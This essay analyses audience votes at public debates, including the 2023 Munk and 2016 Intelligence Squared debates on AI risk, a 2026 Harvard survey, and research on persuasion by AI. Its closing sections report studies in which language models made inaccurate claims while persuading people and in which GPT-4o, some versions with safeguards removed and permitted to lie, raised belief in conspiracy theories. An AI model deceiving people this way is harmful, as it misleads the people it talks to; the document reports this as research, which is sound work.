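The safe spaces debate ("Trigger Warning: Safe Spaces Are Dangerous") is the clearest case. For began with 57% of the audience and Against with 25%. For won over 44% of Against's supporters and lost only 26% of its own to Against. It also attracted 39% of the undecided, compared with 33% for Against. But because For started with more supporters, it lost about 15 points to Against and gained only 11 in return. The undecided added about 7 points to For and 6 to Against, and the totals imply that about 4 points of For supporters became undecided.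 For therefore finished one point down and Against ten points up. O'Connell calls this a cousin of Simpson's paradox, in which an association can reverse when a population is divided into groups (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Simpson's Paradox*, 2021).

O'Connell found that using switching rates instead creates the opposite bias, because sides that start with at least half the vote then nearly always win. One reason may be that the same number of voting errors makes up a larger share of a smaller camp. Suppose that on the first vote at the assisted suicide debate, 3% of the audience press Against when they mean For, another 3% do the reverse, and all of them press the right button on the second vote. It would look as if For had converted about 27% of the Against camp, and Against only 5% of the For camp.

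O'Connell considers the official rule reasonably fair in practice, since most positions start with between 20% and 50% support. But the For side lost six of the seven debates it began with at least 60% support. A statistical test on the 11 debates where For began with 55% or more gave a p-value of 0.42%, meaning a difference this large would be rare if starting support had no effect. O'Connell warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because he chose the cut-off after looking at the data and found no similar trend when the Against side started far ahead.

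### Are the undecided really undecided?

Tabarrok thought the underdogs gained because many people lie in the first vote. The undecided share fell in every debate he looked at, often by a lot. Before a debate on whether it is wrong to pay for sex, about 30% of the audience said they were undecided. Tabarrok found it hard to believe that so many adults had never heard a convincing argument either way, and that most of them then happened to hear one on the same night.

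Voters can inflate their side's gain by lying in the first vote. A committed supporter of the motion who first votes "undecided" and then votes For adds one vote to her side's gain. If she first votes Against, she also takes one vote from the other side's gain, so the gap between the two changes by two. But lying favours underdogs only if their supporters are more likely to do it. If a fifth of each camp first voted "undecided", the lying would not change either side's share of the decided voters between the two votes.

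There are innocent explanations too. Readers of Hanson's post suggested that people may think it polite to seem neutral before they have heard the speakers, or may be used to hiding unpopular opinions. Another reader suggested that the undecided might choose at random when asked again. Random choice would produce an apparent underdog effect in any analysis that leaves out the undecided, as Drutman's and Tabarrok's do. If an audience starts at 50% For, 25% Against and 25% undecided, and the undecided split evenly, both sides gain 12.5 points and the official result is a tie. But the Against side's share of the decided voters rises from 33.3% to 37.5%.

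At least one debater's team has openly proposed strategic voting. Gene Epstein, who directs the Soho Forum, a New York debate series with a libertarian following, described the episode in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*. Before a debate on December 8, the Negative side published a newsletter suggesting that its readers vote strategically. It then won by 2.43 points. Among 300 voters, four Negative supporters could create that margin by first voting for the Affirmative and then switching. Epstein had no evidence that anyone followed the suggestion, and he thinks strategic voters on the two sides tend to cancel out. He treats any margin under 5% as a dead heat, which was the outcome in 14 of the Forum's first 60 debates, and he labelled this result "open to question".

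### Who votes, and on what

People choose to attend these debates, so a swing in the audience's votes may not match the swing the same debate would produce among the public. Mart (2020), in *Winning a Debate at The Soho Forum*, classified the Forum's debates by whether one side held a libertarian position. The libertarian side won 16 of the 21 such debates that had a winner. It may have had better arguments or speakers, but undecided people who attend a libertarian debate series probably lean libertarian already. If so, the audience's leanings can outweigh the disadvantage of starting ahead.

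The two votes may also come from different people. Suppose 200 people in a hall support a motion and 100 oppose it, and 40 of the opponents leave early. Support rises from 67% to 77% without anyone changing their mind. The Soho Forum prevents this by counting only people who vote both times, and Epstein says it is fairly common for people to vote only once. This makes the comparison sound, but it excludes people who left, who may have reacted to the debate differently from those who stayed.

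The audience's understanding of the motion can also change between the votes. According to Open to Debate's transcript of the safe spaces debate, the first speaker for the motion began by saying that she had no objection to student clubs or religious gatherings, and wanted to discuss only large parts of a campus where administrators police speech. Her opponent replied that homes and churches are safe spaces, and that he didn't want to turn whole campuses into them. Someone who moved from For to Against might have changed only her understanding of the motion, and not her view of campus policy. The phrase "existential threat" is at least as open to interpretation as "safe spaces".

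None of these events has a control group, so nobody knows how many people would have changed their answer after a 90-minute neutral lecture, or after thinking about the motion for longer. The second vote also comes within minutes of the closing speeches. One of Hanson's readers argued that listeners are mostly confused at that point and vote for the side whose arguments they remember best. He suggested asking them again a week or a month later, when they have had time to weigh what they heard.

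### What a swing reveals about the truth

Some results are too lopsided for equal switching to explain, and if the votes are honest, they show that one side was more persuasive that night. At an Intelligence Squared debate on free speech at Yale, The Volokh Conspiracy reports, the For side rose from 49% to 66% while Against fell from 27% to 25%. Equal switching shrinks a lead, so it can't explain why a side that started ahead pulled further ahead. It also can't explain an underdog overtaking its opponents unless more than half of each camp switches, because below that rate a minority can approach 50% but not pass it.

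A side can win a before-and-after vote without being right. In March 2007, Intelligence Squared held a debate on the motion "Global warming is not a crisis". The blog post *The East Side Debate* gives the votes as 30% For, 57% Against and 13% undecided beforehand, and 46%, 42% and 12% afterwards. The For side's share of decided voters rose from 34% to 52%. Strategic voting could explain the whole swing only if about 16% of the audience had lied about their views. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, who was on the losing Against side, wrote in *Adventures on the East Side* (2007) that his team had mostly presented the basic position of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

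The audience seems to have moved away from what the best evidence supported, but even this vote leaves some doubt. Grist's *A long rant about facts, persuasion, and global warming* pointed out that whether something is a "crisis" is partly a value judgement, so a listener could have accepted all of the panel's findings and still thought the word was too strong. Asking listeners before and after the debate how much warming they expected would have settled whether their beliefs had become less accurate, but the organisers asked only about the motion.

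How much someone who wasn't at a debate should learn from its result depends partly on how often the side with the better evidence wins. Suppose she gives the motion a 10% chance of being true. If the side with the better evidence wins three times in five, a win for the motion multiplies the odds by 1.5 and should raise her estimate to about 14%. If it wins only half the time, she should stay at 10%. Drutman's data and O'Connell's can't show the real fraction, because hardly any of the motions have an agreed answer to check against. She would also need to know the opening vote. In O'Connell's data, the For sides with the most initial support lost six times out of seven. If sides that popular lose as often when they are right as when they are wrong, another such loss is no reason to change her estimate.

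## What happened to opinion at public debates on AI risk?

The side arguing that AI is an existential threat lost the best-known public debate on AI risk after starting far ahead. On June 22, 2023, four scientists debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" at Toronto's sold-out Roy Thomson Hall, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, spoke for the motion. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute spoke against it. Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, so the audience couldn't simply side with the more eminent team.

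In the opening vote, 67% supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The electronic voting system failed at the end of the debate, so the organisers asked for second votes by email. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, reported an early result of 61% to 39%, a six-point swing to the sceptics. The organisers later gave the result as 64% to 36%, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* puts the swing at four points, and rounding could explain the difference.

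Munk Debates (2023) said in a short notice that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, again confusing the net swing with the number of people who switched. The sceptics need not have been more persuasive, because the other side started larger and would have lost more people even if both sides had switched at the same rate. A rate of about 9% would produce the three-point swing, and a rate of about 18% would produce the early six-point swing.

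It's also possible that nobody switched. We don't know how many people answered the email, and one side may have been more likely to reply. If 50% of the sceptics and 44% of the motion's supporters had voted again, support would have appeared to fall from 67% to 64% even if nobody had changed their mind. Von Wendt suspected instead that the reported swing was too small. In the video, he counted the raised hands of people sitting behind the stage and found almost a tie, and he thought the moderator couldn't see a clear majority in the hall either. A tie in the whole audience would have been a swing of 17 points, but only a small part of the audience sat behind the stage.

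### Who won, and what were they arguing about?

The sceptics won under the Munk rules, although nearly two-thirds of those who voted at the end still supported the motion. Von Wendt, who says he is heavily biased towards Bengio and Tegmark's side, thought their arguments were much stronger and was surprised that they hadn't gained ground. A reader of his post thought LeCun and Mitchell made the best points but moved towards Bengio anyway, because the reader already knew and agreed with everything the sceptics said. In MLST's *Munk Debate on AI Commentary*, the podcasters Tim Scarfe and David Foster complained that Tegmark never gave a credible mechanism for extinction.

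One problem was that the speakers often answered different questions. LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible, but saw no existential threat because engineers would not build systems they couldn't control. Bengio and Tegmark argued that people must recognise the threat before they will do the work needed to prevent it. These positions are closer than they sound. A listener who gives catastrophe a 20% chance if developers ignore safety and a 1% chance if they take it seriously could vote either way, depending on which situation she thinks the motion describes.

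The motion didn't mention a date or a type of AI, but the speakers discussed both at length. Bengio thought superhuman AI might arrive in five to 20 years. LeCun thought something similar might happen, though not through large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Mitchell ruled it out for the foreseeable future. She also argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as misinformation and bias. That is a good objection if the risk is negligible, but the speakers were debating whether it is.

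LeCun and Mitchell gave conflicting reasons not to worry. He thought very powerful AI was coming and would be docile, while she thought it wasn't coming any time soon. A vote against the motion could mean agreement with either of them. If AI advanced faster than Mitchell expected, listeners she had persuaded might become much more worried.

The numbers were also hard to follow. Tegmark put the risk above 10%, and LeCun compared it to the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Von Wendt first recorded Bengio's estimate as 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected him in the comments, saying that the range was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little about AI safety. If a sympathetic viewer taking notes mistook the chance of superhuman AI for the chance of catastrophe, some of the audience probably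 did too.

A few of the claims can now be checked. According to von Wendt's reader, LeCun predicted that language models would soon be obsolete, but the leading AI systems are still built on them. Mitchell expected AI to remain below human level for a long time. Kestin and Soares (2026) point out in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that AI systems became capable of winning the International Mathematical Olympiad over a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. So far, then, the sceptics have been less accurate than their opponents about the pace of progress, and any listeners who left expecting slow progress had probably become less accurate about it too. But LeCun argued mainly that engineers could keep powerful systems under control, and fast progress doesn't show that he was wrong about that.

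### A 29-point swing in 2016

Seven years earlier, the side more worried about AI had won by a wide margin. Intelligence Squared US held a debate in New York on the motion "Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence". The technology critics Andrew Keen and Jaron Lanier argued for it. Their opponents were Martine Rothblatt, who runs a biotechnology company, and James Hughes, who directed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). VICE reported these votes from the hall:

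| | For | Against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 41% | 29% |
| After | 59% | 30% | 11% |

The For side's share of the decided voters rose from 42% to 66%, a gain of 24 points. Drutman found that winning sides gained about ten points on average. Equal switching between the two sides can't explain why the side that started behind finished so far ahead.

The motion's wording may explain some of the For side's gain. An audience member who wrote about the evening for IEET recalled that the double negative confused people. Some may have first voted against the motion because they thought that meant voting against AI, then worked out the right button by the end. If 11% of the audience had made that mistake, the true opening vote would have been 41% For and 30% Against, and the For side would have gained 18 points, equal to the fall in the undecided. The result would have been a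 tie if 20% of the audience had made it, but that is almost half of those who first voted Against, which seems too many. The writer also suggested that some people might have voted strategically, but had no evidence of it and was not neutral, having preferred the arguments of Hughes, whose institute published the piece.

VICE's reporter was one of those who changed sides, and no longer believed that AI would save the world in any meaningful way. This is a much milder belief than expecting AI to destroy it. Keen and Lanier talked mostly about jobs and the near-religious culture around the technology, and Lanier mocked *Terminator* scenarios, so a listener could have voted with them and become less afraid of extinction. Ten years later, nobody can say whether the audience's opinion became more accurate, because the motion didn't specify which promise people should distrust or by when it would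 fail.

Online viewers voted for the other side, 87 to 57. This is weak evidence about persuasion, because there were few votes and no opening figures to compare them with. But it does show how much the verdict can depend on who votes.

### Other motions, other votes

At a debate in Bath in 2018, the organisers asked the audience several questions instead of putting one motion to the vote. There were five speakers, including the computer scientist Joanna Bryson. The audience answered with anonymous clickers before and after the debate, and nobody could see the results until voting closed, which removed one source of social pressure. Bryson noted that the audience was largely optimistic about technology, or at least that people who attend AI events were. More of them thought AI was incompatible with democracy than thought it was bad for society, so some must have believed the first but not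 the second. They may not have noticed the tension, or they may have thought the benefits were worth it. A single vote on whether AI is dangerous would not have revealed this group.

Some later motions combined separate questions. In November 2023, the philosopher Susan Schneider debated the entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe at the Soho Forum. Reason's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* gives a two-part motion: that AI threatens humanity's survival and that government must actively address the threat. The Soho Forum (2023) listed a version that didn't mention government. The difference matters with a libertarian audience, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 30% but expects regulators to make things worse should vote against the longer motion, as should someone who thinks there is no risk at all.

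Speakers also don't always believe what they are arguing. The programmer Dale Lane was asked to argue at the Arts Club that AI does pose an existential threat, but he explains in *Will AI destroy the human race?* that this wasn't really his view. This isn't dishonest in a debating society, but it will mislead listeners who take a speaker's conviction as evidence.

At a small debate, a few people can decide the result. Chevening's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a debate among holders of British government scholarships and fellowships on whether to fear AI, at which "a few members of the crowd" changed sides and reversed the initial vote. Other events don't record whether opinion changed. The Oxford Blue's *ChatGPT vs your tutor* reported that students at the Oxford Union voted 52 to 17 against the motion that ChatGPT is better than a tutor, which wasn't about catastrophe. The only vote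 came at the end, so it can't show whether the speeches had any effect.

In June 2026, the podcaster Liron Shapira defended the claim that AI will probably cause human extinction against a series of challengers at a conference in Berkeley. His case had three parts: that AI far beyond human ability is coming soon, that its developers will fail to align the first such systems with human values, and that the outcome would be lethal even if they succeeded (Shapira, 2026, *Will AI actually destroy humanity?*). The audience voted on when to replace the challenger, but not on the case itself. A vote on each part before and after the debate would have shown where the audience disagreed with him.

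### The Harvard event of March 2026

The most detailed record comes from a Harvard event on March 11, 2026, that wasn't quite a debate. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superhuman AI. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety, and the audience asked questions for another 13. One of Kestin's objections was that language models might understand what people want better than earlier kinds of AI did, because they learn from human writing.

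Soares therefore faced objections but had no opposing speaker. He is also one of the study's two authors, and its main result is favorable to his cause, though the paper sets out its limitations and reports the less favorable findings.

Before and after the event, audience members answered an anonymous survey on the probability of AI existential risk if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints. About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered the first survey and 113 answered the second, but only 89 could be matched across both.

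Among those 89, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 went up and six went down. The shifts depended strongly on how much people said they had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
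| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing before that day. Confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest increase (0.8 points) among people who had heard only a little. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

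The event almost certainly changed what people wrote down, though the average rise of 6.4 points may overstate the change. If the 40 people who answered only the first survey had kept their original views, the average rise would have been 4.4 points. Answers were also grouped into ranges, so someone who went from 59% to 61% would count as moving 20 points. Kestin and Soares also acknowledge that people who have just heard a talk about extinction may feel some pressure to report a higher number, even anonymously.

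Their statistics can't show whether the audience was right to move. They report that, for the people who had heard a little, the data were 512 times more likely if the event pushed people upwards than if up and down were equally likely. Nine people in that group moved, all upwards, and the chance of nine coin tosses all landing heads is 1 in 512. But all nine heard the same talk and could have moved the same way whether its argument was good or bad.

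On the favourable reading, opinion shifted because people learned. Those who knew little had the most to learn and moved furthest, while the experts had heard the arguments before and mostly stayed where they were. The two experts who moved went down, and Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better placed to appreciate objections such as the one about human writing, but with only two people that is a guess. Kestin and Soares also treat the rise in confidence as a sign that people were updating their beliefs and felt clearer about the subject, which is a weak inference because confidence can rise without accuracy.

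The starting estimates count against the favourable reading, that newcomers were catching up with people who had already studied the arguments. If that were so, the better-read groups should have begun with higher estimates, but Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between familiarity and the estimates people gave before the event. Afterwards they found a significant negative relationship, with people who had known less beforehand putting the risk higher. If every group started near the overall average of 50%, people who had heard a little finished around 62% and the experts around 46%. The newcomers ended with higher estimates than the better informed, which suggests that some of their movement came from hearing mainly one side.

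However, people who know little about AI risk rarely spend an evening on a book with that title, and those who do may already be unusually worried. If so, their high starting point could hide a real effect of reading about the subject. The experts may also be a poor guide, because there were only ten and they rated their own expertise.

AI researchers in general are far less worried than this audience was. Kestin and Soares took their question from a 2023 survey in which 1,321 researchers gave a median answer of 5% and an average of 16.2%. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because that survey didn't ask researchers to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Researchers also aren't obviously the right standard. Kestin and Soares point out that knowing the technical difficulties could raise researchers' estimates, while people who choose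 a career in AI may be inclined to expect the problems to be solvable.

By the Brier score, a listener who goes from 50% to 70% becomes more accurate only if the right figure is above 60%. Soares thinks it is far above that, so in his view nearly every listener who raised their estimate became more accurate. Someone who agrees with the median researcher would say the audience started much too high and became less accurate. We can't tell from the survey which view is right, but asking the newcomers again after they had read the best replies to Soares would provide some evidence. If their estimates fell back towards 50%, the talk had probably pushed them too far.

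## Do debate audiences respond to evidence or to delivery?

Soares may have moved his Harvard audience with good evidence or with a confident manner, and a before-and-after survey can't show which. Researchers can try to find out by using transcripts to predict who won a debate. If the predictions are accurate, the features that best predict the winner may show what audiences reward.

Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, studied 108 Intelligence Squared US debates. For each side, they picked out the 20 words that most distinguished its opening statements from its opponents'. In a debate on "Millennials don't stand a chance", the For side's words included "debt" and "college", and the Against side's included "volunteer" and "economy". They then measured how often each side used its own words and its opponents' words during the open discussion.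 They also counted new words that one side introduced during the discussion and the other side took up at least twice.

Winners took up more of these new points than losers did, usually to attack them. Three readers checked a sample of 50 and judged that opponents challenged the point in 26 cases and supported it in seven. Winners also seemed to repeat their own opening points less, though that difference could be due to chance.

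A statistical model based on these patterns picked the winner 63% of the time, or 65% when it used only the most informative ones, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that counted only laughter and applause got 60%. That is about three fewer debates out of 105 than the 63% model, a difference too small to reliably show which is better.

Speakers may challenge their opponents' points because they have better evidence or merely because they are quick. In the millennials debate, the Against side said that 73% of millennials had volunteered for a nonprofit in 2012. The For side, which won easily, replied that young people volunteer to get into college or because their high school requires it. That reply is strong if true, but the speaker gave no figures in the passage that Zhang and colleagues quote.

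Sides that start behind tend to gain, so comparing two votes doesn't remove the effect of the audience's prior leaning, although Zhang and colleagues also assumed it does. Those sides may have more need to attack the popular view, which could be the only reason winners attack more.

### What makes an argument "strong"?

In *Winning on the Merits* (2017), Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues tried to separate content from style in 118 debates from the same series. They used a program to divide each debate into about 14 topics, and assumed that each topic was either strong or weak for each side. In a debate on the death penalty, for example, the execution of innocent people might help the abolitionists however they phrase it. The program inferred which topics were strong by finding the combination of strength labels and style features, such as questions, pronouns and emotional words, that best accounted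 for the winners of 117 debates. It then predicted the winner of the one left out, and repeated this for every debate.

A standard model using only style features was right 66.1% of the time. Adding the inferred strengths raised this to 73.7%, or nine more debates. But when the program began its search from random labels, it was right 67.8% of the time, only two debates better than style alone. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between the starting methods, but with so few debates it is hard to say how much content adds.

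In this model, "strong" material is roughly material that resembles what winners use. Nobody checked whether the arguments were true. Wang and colleagues suggest that the gory details of a murder are naturally persuasive material for supporters of the death penalty, but those details are not evidence of whether executions deter crime. A program trained on the 2007 climate debate would learn to rate the winning side's material as strong, even though the other side had presented the mainstream science.

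Some independent evidence suggests that content mattered. Three people read 20 of the debates without knowing the results, and on average they rated 44% of the winners' topics as strong, compared with 30% of the losers'. They had never heard the speakers, so a good voice can't explain their preference. But the readers agreed only weakly, scoring 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They were also judging how strong the arguments seemed, so clever wording could have impressed them as easily as it impressed the audience.

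### Undecided listeners and a fluent machine

Longpré, Durmus and Cardie (2019) concluded in *Persuasion of the Undecided* that undecided listeners pay more attention to content, which would be encouraging because these listeners often settle the result. They studied Debate.org, a website where people argued in writing and other users recorded whom they agreed with before and after each debate. In 4,360 cases an undecided user picked a side, and in 2,642 a user switched sides. The researchers built models to predict which side had persuaded each user. The best models were right 69% of the time for undecided users and 68% for switchers, compared with 57% and 59% for always guessing the more common answer.

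The conclusion depends on some odd labels. Longpré and colleagues counted citations of sources as style, along with swear words and references to the opponent, and counted verbs such as "should" and "may" as content. Their models for undecided users did slightly better without the citations and other style features, so the result could also mean that people who had already taken a side cared more about sources. The differences are also tiny. Giving the model for undecided users the features that worked best for switchers lowered its accuracy by less than a percentage point.

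A cleaner test would use a debater who presents better than her opponents but has no better evidence. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) came close to this by entering a language model, Llama 3.1 405B, in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced humans. Five people rated each debate without knowing who the debaters were. They generally scored the model higher on clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on most measures of substance, including evidence and originality.

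The model won 51.2% of the time, less often than it should have if polish decided debates. However, 100 debates leave a margin of error of several points, and clear, formal presentation may not be the kind that persuades people. The raters' opinions also tended to shift towards the side they had chosen as the winner. Good debating may have persuaded them, or they may have given the win to the side that had persuaded them for some other reason.

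### What debating does to the speakers

A listener who can't judge the evidence might instead consider whether the speaker believes what she is saying. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele found a problem with this approach in *Self-Persuasion* (2021). They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random and give teams 15 minutes to prepare. Because the assignment is random, any difference in belief between the two sides must come from the assignment or from chance.

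The debaters estimated the probability of facts that would help one side or the other. For a motion to regret the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement, for example, they estimated the chance that more than 35% of UK citizens in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for Britain in the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone. The two sides' beliefs matched at the start of the tournament. After 15 minutes of preparation, before any speeches, their estimates differed by seven percentage points, with each side giving higher probabilities to the facts that suited it. Debaters also thought teams arguing their side in other rooms were about six points more likely to win.

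An hour of debate did not clearly bring the two sides' views back towards each other. Afterwards, the gap on facts was five points and the gap in confidence had grown slightly, but both changes could be due to chance. Schwardmann and colleagues had about a four-in-five chance of detecting a halving of the gap on facts. The debaters had been listening, since they could now list an average of 3.5 arguments for the other side, up from 2.8.

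Disagreements that came from the debaters' own politics shrank. Before the debate, debaters whose politics matched the motion gave the facts supporting it probabilities 4.6 points higher than other debaters did, and afterwards the difference was 1.4 points. The researchers suggest this happened because many debaters were arguing against their own leanings, so the debate did not reinforce them. This is a hopeful result for audiences, who hear both sides without having to defend either, but unlike audiences, the debaters had also spent an hour working on the arguments.

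The study also allows a direct comparison of accuracy. Debaters could win a cash prize for good estimates, and their chance of winning was one minus the Brier score, where lower scores are better. At the two online competitions, the adjudicators, who had no side to argue, answered the same questions:

| Who answered | Chance of winning the prize | Implied Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicators | 69.3% | 0.307 |
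| Debaters, €5 prize | 65.6% | 0.344 |
| Debaters, €50 prize | 65.3% | 0.347 |

The debaters were less accurate than the adjudicators, and a prize ten times larger made no difference. Skill may explain part of the gap, because adjudicators tend to be experienced debaters, and more experienced debaters drifted only about half as much on factual questions. Both groups scored worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% to every question.

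These effects were about a fifth of the size of those in earlier laboratory studies, but they came from only 15 minutes of preparation. Speakers in debates on AI risk have often argued the same case for years. They also chose their side, usually because they believed it, so their conviction carries some information, but it may also come partly from arguing. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their assigned side received higher marks, so a speaker can gain from believing her own case even when it is wrong.

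### Do audiences learn anything?

Election debates have much larger audiences than Oxford-style ones, and researchers have better data on how those audiences respond. Le Pennec and Pons (2019), in *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?*, used surveys that asked people how they intended to vote and then, after the election, how they had voted. The two answers matched for 71% of people sixty days before an election, and that share had risen by 17 points by the last day. If a televised debate helps people make up their minds, the share of matching answers should jump just after it.

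Le Pennec and Pons looked for this jump after 56 debates in seven countries and found none. Their data rule out an average effect of more than half a percentage point. Voters changing their minds in opposite directions could produce a net swing of zero, but they couldn't produce this result. The debates also had no detectable effect on how settled people's beliefs about the candidates were, or on which issues they thought most important.

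These data don't prove that viewers learned nothing. A voter who learned new facts but still preferred the same candidate would look the same in them as one who learned nothing. Most voters have also been hearing about candidates for president or prime minister for months before a televised debate. People who don't watch may pick up the main points from the news the next day, which makes the effect of watching harder to detect.

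Any effect may also wear off quickly. Le Pennec and Pons describe a laboratory experiment by Fridkin and colleagues in which the final US presidential debate of 2004 had large immediate effects on what 145 participants thought of the candidates. Le Pennec and Pons themselves measured voting intentions one to three days after debates and found no effect. Audiences at Oxford-style debates vote right after the debate, when any such reaction is strongest.

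Debates seem to influence people more where they have little other information. In Sierra Leone, the economists Bidwell, Casey and Glennerster filmed debates between parliamentary candidates and showed them in randomly chosen communities. Voters who saw the debates knew more about politics and the candidates, and the screenings changed how people voted. Le Pennec and Pons think the scarcity of political information there may partly explain why the effects were much larger than in their own study.

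On AI risk, many listeners are probably more like the voters in Sierra Leone than like viewers of a presidential debate. This would fit the Harvard results, in which people who had heard only a little about the subject changed their opinions the most. But voters in Sierra Leone could learn facts, such as a candidate's position on a policy, and researchers could check their answers. A newcomer to AI risk can likewise learn what Bengio and LeCun think without knowing which of them is right.

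### When researchers can check every claim

Unlike stage debates, conversations with AI systems give researchers thousands of complete transcripts in which they can check every factual claim. Researchers can use them to study whether accurate claims persuade people more than inaccurate ones, although these conversations aren't debates, since the listener can reply and there is no opposing speaker.

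Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had language models try to persuade 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues. They gave the models different instructions and compared people's opinions afterwards with those of a control group. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Telling a model to appeal to the listener's moral values worked worse than the plain instruction.

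These listeners were responding to information, or at least to what looked like it. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professionals, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. The models were less accurate when instructed to focus on facts. For one version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under the others. In the most persuasive set-ups, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of about six claims and 16% across all set-ups. A listener in the most persuasive set-ups therefore heard roughly 16 accurate claims and seven inaccurate ones, instead of five and one.

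The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. Across the study, false claims didn't add to persuasiveness once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A persuasive model may simply run out of accurate claims and start making false ones.

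### Champion debaters against AI

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In text conversations, the debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. The AI systems beat the canvassers by 5.9 points.

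Most of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They made 54% more factual claims afterwards but were still 4.1 points behind the AI. The AI had been writing 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. The gap between the AI and the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

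Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of factual claims they made, true or false, accounted for 89% of the variation in their persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. This is a correlation across a small number of groups, so it doesn't prove that making more claims causes more persuasion. But participants showed little sign of noticing errors. Their sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false. Inaccurate claims were also as closely associated as accurate ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot.

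Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, is more optimistic. Quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), he argues that if persuasion requires facts, then what persuaders can talk people into depends on what they can reasonably claim about reality. He is right that the results count against the idea that people fall for charm, since human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts. But his argument assumes that listeners can tell facts from claims that only sound factual, and in this study they mostly couldn't.

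People could check each step of an argument about the logic puzzles in their heads, but they can't check a statistic about immigration that way. Most of what speakers present as evidence about AI is more like the statistic.

The 2026 experiments used only text, so they didn't measure the effect of a speaker's voice and presence. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in writing. That suggests delivery matters less than many people suppose, though a short political video is very different from a 90-minute debate in a theatre.

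When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect of a single public debate may fade just as much, whether it made people's beliefs more accurate or less.

### How facts correct and how they mislead

Political opinions can't be scored as right or wrong, so these experiments can't show whether people ended up closer to the truth. Conspiracy theories are easier to check. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with an AI could durably reduce people's belief in them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues then tested whether such conversations could also increase belief.

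Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and talked to an AI that argued either for it or against it. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false, so a fall in belief nearly always meant a gain in accuracy. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. In the first, the researchers used a version without its safeguards, and in the second, the ordinary version. Both had permission to lie. In the third, they told the ordinary version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Belief is on a scale from 0 to 100:

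| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Ordinary | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

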